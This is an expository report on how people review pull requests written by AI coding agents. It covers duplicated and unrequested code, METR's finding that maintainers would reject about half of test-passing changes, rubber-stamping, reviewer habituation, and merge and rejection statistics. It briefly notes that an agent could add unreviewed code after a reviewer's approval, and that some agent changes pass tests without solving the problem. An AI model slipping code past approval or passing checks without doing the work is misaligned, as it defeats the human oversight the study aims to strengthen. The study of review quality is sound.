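Goel and colleagues traced unneeded code to the step that produced it and found that 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix, and only 4% from exploring or debugging. Additions like this are therefore rarely leftovers that a cleanup tool could remove. The agents' tests also caught only 31% of the bugs planted in unneeded code, compared with 73% of those in needed code.

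### Search the code outside the change

The third fault is that `count_days` does the same job as `days_since`, a function the shop already uses on its refund page. The reviewer can't see this in the change itself and finds it by searching the codebase for "days". Both functions work, so no test will fail. But if the shop later decides not to count days when its warehouse is closed, someone will have to remember to change both.

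GitHub suggests a quick search for every new helper function before reviewing the main logic. This saves time when a change adds many helpers, because the reviewer doesn't have to study code that the submitter will have to remove. The reviewer should also search for code that calls any function the agent altered. Here both functions are new, so nothing else depends on them yet.

Duplicate code can build up while every test passes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 sequences of five programming tasks, each building on the agent's earlier work. They tested four models, each with two sets of tools. The share of sequences containing a rewritten version of an existing function rose from 14% after the first task to 51% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

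The agents had often seen the code they failed to reuse. They opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written earlier, but called only 67–86% of them. Access to existing code is therefore not enough to keep an agent from duplicating it. A language model wrote the tasks and the solutions that defined what agents should have reused, so the rates may differ in real projects.

Reviewers point out existing code in a small share of comments. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used software to look up the names of files and functions that people mentioned in 92,042 comments on agent-generated pull requests. In 6.5% of the comments, at least one name matched existing project code that the pull request hadn't touched. One comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1–1.4%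 of comments had a match, so coincidence explains little of the result. In a checked sample, the software missed about 41% of such references and about 18% of its matches were wrong, which puts the true share nearer 9%.

Comments like these were more common in larger projects, where there is more existing code to mention. The odds rose by about 40% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, for both agent and human pull requests. The main comparison within the same projects found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared under some other reasonable methods. Some of the "human" pull requests may also contain unlabeled agent code. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents' need for such pointers increases faster than people's as a project grows. It counts only what reviewers noticed, so it can't show how many duplicates they missed.

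### What reviewers raise

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, took a broader look at review comments. They collected 19,450 comments on specific lines in 3,177 agent-generated pull requests from popular GitHub projects. They grouped the comments into 12 themes and had a small language model, Gemma 3, label each one. After removing unusable labels, they had 19,007 comments:

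| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Correctness, logic and features | 38.5% |
| Simplifying or restructuring code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10% |
| Tests | Just over 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Build settings, performance, automated workflows and command-line tools | About 4% together |

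The largest theme mixes bugs with feature suggestions, so it isn't comparable to the 14% of comments about defects that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. Comments about simplifying or undoing code make up almost a quarter of the total, which fits the evidence of duplicated and unrequested code.

Haider and Zimmermann also compared 2,035 merged pull requests with 483 that were closed without merging. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of the rejected pull requests and 3.1% of the merged ones. Documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of the rejected ones and 12.5% of the merged ones, perhaps because reviewers are more willing to discuss documentation once the code looks sound. These differences are small, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

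The model's labels matched a person's for 79% of the comments in a test sample. The study has no human-written pull requests for comparison. The paper also doesn't mention excluding comments by AI reviewers, so the table may include issues they raised.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes its tests?

Comments don't show how much acceptable-looking code is good enough to merge. In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a more direct test. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. An automated grader runs tests on each finished change.

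Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of these tasks. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the grader. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the grader was rejecting good work. Those 31 changes covered 27 tasks, and METR found that the grader had rejected good work on only one of them.

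The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as usual and weren't told who or what had written each one. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason. They knew that the changes had passed tests, but couldn't run the projects' automated checks themselves. METR hadn't asked the agents to write tests, so it told the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which made acceptance easier.

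Maintainers don't accept every good change, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used this figure as a baseline:

corrected acceptance rate = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

Suppose a model passes the grader on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would accept 24 of its changes. The raw gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing the model's 24% acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accept human-written changes, gives a corrected rate of about 35% and reduces the gap to 25 points. Without the correction, a reader would blame the model for refusals that human-written changes also receive.

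In the study, the average gap was 35 points before the correction and 24 after. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline rests on only 47 changes. From sampling error alone, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. That range would put the corrected rate in the example between 30% and 44%, still well below 60%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would raise the baseline and make the AI changes look worse by comparison.

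METR sorted the refusals into poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem, though a few had no recorded reason. So some changes that passed the tests still didn't fix the issue. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer changes that failed the tests and more that maintainers refused only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

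The gap also affects estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes the grader half of the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but that maintainers would accept its work half of the time only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this trend was no longer significant when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

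The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable code, and suggests that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study also covers just three projects and mostly small fixes, and its newest model dates from September 2025. An earlier study by METR (2025) used harder tasks, but only 18 of them, and METR's own staff judged the results.

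### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some rules are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that breaks a blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for correctness and quality.

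One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of longer warnings but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of those longer warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker.

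Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter rules. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These figures are average scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

FrontierCode also has no human baseline. In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because checks often found edge cases that the original had missed. Some of the human-written changes might therefore fail the benchmark's rules too. Similarly, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had merged.

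## Telling real review from rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping, or approving a change without checking it, is hard to spot because everyday approvals often come with no reasons. The maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, gave reasons for nearly all of their refusals.

### Four histories of one merged change

Suppose the online shop merges a corrected return button, which counts 30 days from delivery. Any of these things may have happened first:

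| What happened | What the log contains | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the change | A merge without an approval | The log itself, unless people discussed the change elsewhere |
| A reviewer read it carefully and had nothing to add | A silent approval | The reviewer can explain what the page shows before the parcel arrives |
| A reviewer approved it without reading it | A silent approval | The reviewer never opened the files |
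| A reviewer read every line but misunderstood the code | A silent approval | The reviewer gives a wrong explanation |

The question has to be one the description doesn't answer. A reviewer can learn from the task that the button disappears after 30 days, but has to follow the code to know what the button does while the delivery date is blank.

Reviewers rubber-stamp a change when they approve it without reading it. A reviewer who reads the change but misunderstands it has still made an honest effort, and might catch a missing test but would probably miss a wrong rule.

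Even when a pull request has no recorded review, someone may have read the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 9.6% of agent-generated pull requests within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Nobody can read much code in two minutes, but some submitters may have read it before opening the pull request.

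### Why comment counts and approval times mislead

In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on those, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through. This ended silent reviews, but a compulsory comment doesn't show how closely someone read the code, because a reviewer can always comment on something minor like a variable name.

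Approval times help identify rubber-stamping only when they are extremely short. Someone who approves a 600-line change one minute after first seeing it can't have read it carefully. A manager can learn almost nothing from a long delay, because the pull request may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

Even time spent looking at code is an imperfect measure of how carefully someone reviewed it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at complex passages for up to 60% longer when the passages had this label. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly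 changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't check who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

Several signs together give a team better evidence. Rubber-stamping is likely if a reviewer often approves large changes within seconds, doesn't open the main files and can't answer questions about them afterwards. The team should also check which version the reviewer approved. GitHub records this and can cancel an approval when the code changes, but *Who Approved This?* notes that it cancels approvals only where the team has set protection rules. Without them, an agent could add unreviewed code after the approval.

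### When the same records support opposite conclusions

Changing who counts as a reviewer can reverse a result. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had received both agent-generated and human ones. They identified agents from account names, branch names and commit data, so some of the "human" pull requests probably contain agent code. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

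| People in the review | Agent-generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author reviewed about 25% of agent-generated pull requests and 48% of human ones, counting the developer who directed the agent as the author. If the agent is the author instead, that developer is a reviewer, and the share for agent-generated pull requests rises to about 66%. Both definitions are defensible, because the developer is checking code they didn't write, but they also set the task and may have misunderstood it in the same way as the agent.

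Human review coverage also rose quickly. In mid-2025, more than half of all merged agent-generated pull requests in these projects had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests. By contrast, human review coverage fell at the company that told its engineers to double their output.

Wider coverage doesn't mean that people read closely. Half of the agent-generated pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so people may have been skipping changes that looked safe.

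### How reviewers change with practice

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether individual reviewers become less strict as they see more agent-generated code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-generated pull requests on GitHub, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months of 2025. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

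| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers didn't simply become more lenient towards everyone. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, but it would be wrong, or at least unsupported, to treat the longer times as a sign of care.

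Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, with people checking less after many uneventful reviews. They point out that comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. But that would also happen if the agents had improved, because better code gives reviewers more to approve and less to comment on. Approvals tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in agents. But experience grows with time, so the two are hard to separate. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't settle the question.

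A project may also start reviewing more of its agents' changes while its reviewers become habituated and read each change less closely.

### What makes review shallow

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of these causes from what developers write online. They gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, attaching a quotation to each label. The researchers then combined the labels by hand into 26 factors and 67 links between them. For example, one link runs from higher review load to shallower reading.

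Most effects in the theory work through how closely people read and how skilled they are at reviewing. A heavy load leaves less time for each change and tires reviewers, so they care less about doing the job well. Shallow reading then lets faults through and teaches the reviewer less about the code, which makes the next review harder and encourages more shallow reading. Agent-written code is harder still to review because often nobody can explain why it was written that way, so even an attentive reviewer has less to check it against.

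According to the theory, tidy-looking code is a separate cause of rubber-stamping, because clean formatting and sensible names make reviewers less suspicious. Experience of an agent's inconsistency makes them more suspicious. Sending a tired reviewer fewer changes may help, but a reviewer with plenty of time can still trust polished code too easily.

The theory describes what practitioners believe, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Its sources include companies selling tools and people with unusually strong opinions. But it turns a vague complaint about rubber-stamping into claims that researchers could test one at a time.

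*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as AI-written made no clear difference. Large pull requests may cause the same problem, though long code isn't always complex.

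A team's targets can pressure reviewers to approve. If managers count merged pull requests, a reviewer who asks a difficult question delays a merge that would count toward a colleague's total. Passing tests then give the reviewer an easy reason to approve.

Reviewers say they resist this with agents' code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.2% said working through critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also said they would rely less on test coverage for AI-written code. If they were still unsure about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if it was human-written. But these are stated intentions, and the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved more of agents' changes over time.

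People can rely too much on anything an agent produces, including its explanations, a tendency called automation bias. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* gives the example of a tool that links a small visual change to an unrelated issue. If the submitter accepts the link without checking, other tools may summarise the change wrongly and assign it to a reviewer with the wrong expertise. Comments from AI reviewers carry a similar risk.

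People who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 130 of 203 developers said they often did this for at least one kind of action, such as running a command. How often they did it had no clear link to their general code-review habits.

### Redundant code and a friendlier tone

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for signs that reviewers are missing a particular weakness in agents' code. They measured redundancy in 617 pull requests from one Python project, crewAI. A model turned each function into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to functions that do similar things. The researchers then compared every new function with every existing one:

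redundancy score = highest cosine similarity between any new function and any existing function

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.2 and 0.8, its redundancy score is 0.8. The researchers left out functions that developers had only moved or renamed.

Agent-generated pull requests had an average score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for human ones. The score measures only the closest match, so 0.287 doesn't mean that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. Pull requests that add more functions also tend to score higher, because each new function is another chance of a high score. The result fits Ma and colleagues' finding that agents often rewrite functions they have already seen, but it comes from one project, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

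Huang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on a broader set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted. They were also more often sad, so calling them "warmer" is only partly right.

The researchers suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less alert, which lets redundancy build up unnoticed. They didn't check whether reviewers were friendlier towards the most redundant changes, which would have tested this idea. Reviewers may be polite because they see little point in getting angry at a machine, and a polite reviewer can still be strict. The emotion model was also trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical comments.

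### What people notice in unfamiliar code

Experiments can measure understanding more directly by planting faults. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and professional developers were given three small Java tasks. Each participant wrote a solution to one task alone and to another with help from a chat model, and read only the description of the third. The researchers didn't tell participants that a test of understanding would follow.

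They then planted four faults in each participant's own two solutions and five in a prepared solution to the third task. A typical fault changed a plus to a minus or moved a limit by one. Participants had to find the faults without running the code.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Marked lines that were not faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a chat model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
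| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The average time needed per fault differed significantly between all three conditions. A reviewer's situation is usually closest to the last row, though participants had the advantage of knowing that the code contained faults and having only one short method to search. Professional reviewers, on the other hand, can run the code and use tests. Two of the three prepared solutions came from a language model and one from an established library, so the last row shows the effect of unfamiliarity rather than of AI authorship.

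The middle row is more relevant to submitters. The chat model cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15 and added only half a minute to the search for faults. But ten participants admitted to checking its code only superficially, and one of them described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done." The search for faults might take much longer in larger programs, though this experiment can't show that.

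The gap may be wider with agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. The difference was unclear only on questions about how the page would behave if the code changed, which are probably the questions most like a reviewer's work.

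How the agent users accepted edits may also have affected their scores. The six who sometimes accepted edits automatically averaged 62% on the questions, and the seven who sometimes accepted them file by file averaged 78%. These groups are tiny, and the file-by-file group also knew more about web programming at the start. That group still averaged less than the chatbot users, which suggests that reading an agent's edits doesn't fully replace writing code.

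*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) similarly found that when people worked on an existing codebase with GitHub's Copilot, their performance improved but their comprehension didn't. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

These three experiments are weak evidence about reviewing agent-generated pull requests. The tasks were small, many participants were students, and the models in the two 2026 experiments are well behind current ones. None of the experiments measured how many faults professional reviewers missed in an agent's pull request. But they do show that working code and a successfully completed task are poor evidence that anyone understands the result.

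### What might keep reviewers reading

Asking a reviewer to explain a change is the most direct way to find out whether they understood it. A colleague could ask what happens in one unusual case, ideally in conversation so that the reviewer can't paste the question into a chatbot. Results from Balepur and colleagues support using questions to detect poor understanding, but don't show that questions help reviewers find more faults. Asking people to rate their own understanding is less reliable. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, higher ratings went with faster fault-finding, but 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to both of their solutions.

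How much delay explanations add depends on how busy the team is. If they add three minutes to each hour-long review, the team that could review 10 pull requests a day can review only about 9.52. By the queue formula, the average delay rises from half a day to about two thirds of a day when 8 pull requests arrive daily, and from two days to about 42 when 9.5 arrive. A team that close to capacity should ask for explanations only on high-risk changes and a few others chosen at random.

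Written reasons for approval take less time and leave a record. A useful reason names something the reviewer checked, such as "I followed an order that hasn't arrived yet, and the button stays hidden." Without that detail, reviewers will fill a required box with "looks good", much as compulsory comments can lead them to remark on names. An agent can also write a convincing reason for a reviewer who has read nothing. The older finding that undiscussed changes were associated with more defects gives some indirect support for written reasons, but it concerned voluntary discussion.

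Limiting how much each person reviews deals with fatigue, but it lengthens queues or requires more reviewers. The advice from Cisco to stop after 60 to 90 minutes is a rough starting point. Yu and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but haven't tested either. Rotation may send changes to people who know the code less well, whose comments tend to be less useful. Long runs of approvals are also common among honest reviewers. If 90% of changes deserve approval, a careful reviewer has about a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

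A team can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting faults, whereas the other methods give only indirect evidence. Someone adds a known fault to a realistic change, sends it for review and records whether the reviewer finds it. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues shows that planted faults can reveal differences in understanding, but not that they improve everyday review. The faults should resemble those the team's agents make, because catching simple slips like a wrong sign is little evidence that a reviewer would notice duplicated functions or a misread task.

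Planting faults probably takes the most work of the four methods. Someone has to prepare the faults, reviewers spend time on changes that nobody will use, and a technical block must keep those changes from merging. Small trials also give imprecise results. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A trial of that size can expose a review process that catches almost nothing, but it is too small to rank individual reviewers. Telling reviewers in advance that some changes will contain planted faults is fairer, though they may then read more carefully than usual during the trial.

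## Asking for changes, merging or rejecting

Once reviewers understand a change, they have to decide whether to merge it, reject it or ask for changes. A reviewer who finds a fault in a colleague's code usually leaves a comment and waits for a new version. If an agent wrote the code, the reviewer can also instruct the agent directly or have it start again.

| Choice | When it costs least | What can go wrong |
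|---|---|---|
| Comment for the submitter | Only the submitter knows the answer, or they would otherwise repeat the mistake | The change waits again, and the submitter may just pass the comment to the agent |
| Instruct the agent | The fault is clear and a test can confirm the fix | The agent changes something else as well |
| Edit the code | The fix is shorter than an explanation of it | Nobody else checks the edit |
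| Restart the task | The whole approach is wrong | Someone has to read a new change from the beginning |
| Merge | Any remaining faults are trivial | Nobody comes back to fix them |
| Close | The team doesn't want the change | The submitter never learns why |

In its original version of the online shop's return button, the agent hid the button for sale items. The code doesn't show whether the shop takes those back, so the reviewer asks the submitter. The reviewer tells the agent to count from the delivery date, hide the button while that date is blank, and add a test in which the order and delivery dates differ. Replacing the duplicate function with the existing one takes a minute, so the reviewer does it alone.

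Whether to instruct the agent or edit the code depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to write an instruction and check the result. If each attempt has an 80% chance of working, the reviewer spends an average of 12.5 minutes (10/0.8). At 40% the average is 25 minutes, and a 15-minute edit would be quicker. Reviewers rarely know these chances in advance, but two failed attempts at the same fault suggest that a third may fail too. Sometimes the agent can't continue. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 rejected bug fixes and found that in 26 of them the agent had broken down or hit a usage limit.

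Restarting takes up the reviewer's time, even though the agent does the rewriting. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read a 20-line revision to a 200-line change in six minutes, while a new 200-line attempt takes an hour.

A long discussion of an agent-generated pull request may mean it is worth starting over. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests, but 2.8% lower odds for agent-generated ones. The researchers suggest that heavy discussion of an agent's change reflects how much correction it needs. The effects are small, and comments don't necessarily cause either outcome.

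### Who comments, and on what

Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), the public dataset that researchers also used to predict review effort. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a smaller set with fuller records, covering 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow.

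Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of the smaller set. They then looked only at projects with both agent-generated and human pull requests:

| | Agent-generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those with a review, agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
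| Of those with a review, people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those with a review, both | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Share of all pull requests with a human review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part about equally often in both groups, and they usually reviewed agents' changes alongside an AI tool. The low 8.1% figure therefore doesn't mean they ignored those changes.

Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of human comments on agents' changes told an agent what to do, such as fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on human changes. They identified these comments by searching for an agent's name together with a command such as "fix" or "rebase". Their automatic labels, which also covered commands to other automated tools, matched a manual check for 96.5% of 800 comments.

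A steering comment can still reflect careful review, because someone may have to read the code closely to know what to ask for. The remaining comments aren't all judgements of the code, since they include short remarks like "thanks". The researchers counted silent approvals as no review and didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Their figures therefore describe how people communicate in pull requests better than how thoroughly they check the code.

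### How much revision agents' changes need

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 open-source projects with an equal number that the same developers had submitted to the same projects and that showed no signs of the tool. The Claude Code pull requests all came from the tool's first nine weeks, February 24 to April 30, 2025. The comparison pull requests went back to April 2024 where necessary.

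| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged without later revisions | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median number of later commits, if revised | 2 | 2 |

Only the difference in merge rates was statistically significant. Of the Claude Code pull requests that developers revised, 47.7% received bug fixes, 29.0% documentation updates and 27.1% restructuring. Claude was credited as a co-author of later commits in 41.1% of them, so the agent also helped with the revisions.

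These results show similar amounts of visible revision, but the effort may have differed. Watanabe and colleagues counted commits, files and lines, and finding a fault in unfamiliar code can take much longer than changing the faulty line. They treated a pull request with one commit as unrevised, which misses any corrections a developer makes before submitting the agent's code or by rewriting that first commit afterwards. An agent that submits its original work in three commits, however, appears to have needed two revisions.

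The figure is much lower when only revisions that involved a reviewer are counted. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent-generated pull requests from AIDev. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback. In another 7.7%, reviewers added their own commits, commonly to add missing tests, correct the setup of automated checks or follow a project's conventions. Another 5.5% were unclear, and the rest were merged with no visible revision of either kind.

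Reviewers gave feedback that led to revisions, or edited the code, in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Copilot works from its own account, and developers can give it instructions in the pull request, while developers submit Codex's work under their own names and may do most of their correcting before anyone else can see the code.

### One set of merges, two acceptance rates

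The acceptance rate is the share of closed pull requests that were merged, but not every study calculates it that way. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's smaller set, a total that includes those still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes open pull requests.

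| Submitted by | Merged, as a share of all | Merged, as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | No figure | 82.6% |

Claude Code's two percentages are both based on the same 271 merges, divided by 459 pull requests in one column and 380 in the other. Copilot trails Devin by 11 points in the first column but by only half a point in the second, because far more of Copilot's pull requests were still open.

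An agent's overall merge rate also depends partly on the type of task and the type of project. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Peralta and colleagues studied only projects with at least 500 stars, and these merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests.

### Why many rejections have no visible reason

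Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected pull requests and sorted them by what the record showed:

| Reason for rejection | Share | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear agent failure | 35.7% | Failed tests, or a comment that the change didn't work |
| Project workflow | 31.2% | A duplicate, a long silence, a submission made only as a test |
| No visible reason | 33.1% | No comment or failed check to explain the closure |

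Someone who closes a pull request on GitHub doesn't have to explain why. They may have found a better solution, lost interest or settled the matter in a conversation elsewhere. Some submitters never wanted the change merged. In one case that Nakashima and colleagues found, the submitter wrote, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

Sometimes no person makes the decision. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a pull request to the calendar software Cal.com that no person commented on. Devin posted that it was closing the pull request because of inactivity, and the pull request closed a second later. In AIDev this counts as a rejection, like a maintainer's refusal.

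Only 35.7% of rejections show a clear agent failure, but the true share could be as high as 68.8%, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were also agent failures. Among rejections with a visible reason, agent failures made up slightly more than half. Devin also accounts for 153 of the 353 cases, and many of its rejections involved project workflow. Without Devin, the share of clear agent failures rises to 44.5%.

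Other studies found even more unexplained rejections:

| Study | Rejected pull requests examined | No clear reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 from five agents | 33.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes from four agents, excluding Codex | 49.3% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | 480 performance fixes from six agents | 61% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 from Claude Code | 64.1% |
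| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 from five agents | 69.0% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 109 from people | 62.4% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things as a reason. Peralta and colleagues counted a failed automated check, for example, while Nakashima and colleagues relied on the discussion. The last row suggests that giving no reason is mostly a habit of open-source projects rather than a response to agents, and METR's study suggests that maintainers will give reasons when asked.

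Of the 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 228 had closed without meaningful human involvement. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 had failed automated checks. Only 34 were clearly incorrect or incomplete, but nobody had judged the code in many of the others.

An unexplained rejection may still be correct. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. Six delivered at least half of the claimed improvement, four delivered less than half, and 13 showed none or made performance worse. The trial was small, and an agent had to construct most of the test workloads. But it suggests that maintainers who rejected these changes usually lost little, even though only 3% of all the rejected fixes had received a request for measurements.

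Rejected changes can also take up a lot of reviewers' time. Abujadallah and colleagues found that the median bug fix rejected for a faulty implementation had 103 changed lines, which takes about half an hour to read at 200 lines an hour. In their data, 46.4% of the four agents' bug fixes were rejected, and the rejected fixes drew about as many comments as the merged ones. The researchers therefore call almost half of all comments wasted. That goes too far, because a comment is useful if it keeps a faulty change out of the codebase.

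Reviewers could avoid some of this waste by giving the reason in one sentence whenever they close a change, such as "Duplicate of the refund fix" or "Right idea, but use the existing date function." The submitter can then put the reason into the next prompt. Working out the reason later takes longer. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 person-hours reading 326 unmerged fixes and cataloguing the reasons, or roughly 18 minutes each.

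### Equally good agents with different scores

Suppose two agents produce equally good code. Lenient projects merge 90% of it, and strict ones merge 50%.

| | In lenient projects | In strict projects | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 merged | 10 of 20 merged | 82% |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 merged | 40 of 80 merged | 58% |

Agent A looks far better only because more people use it in lenient projects.

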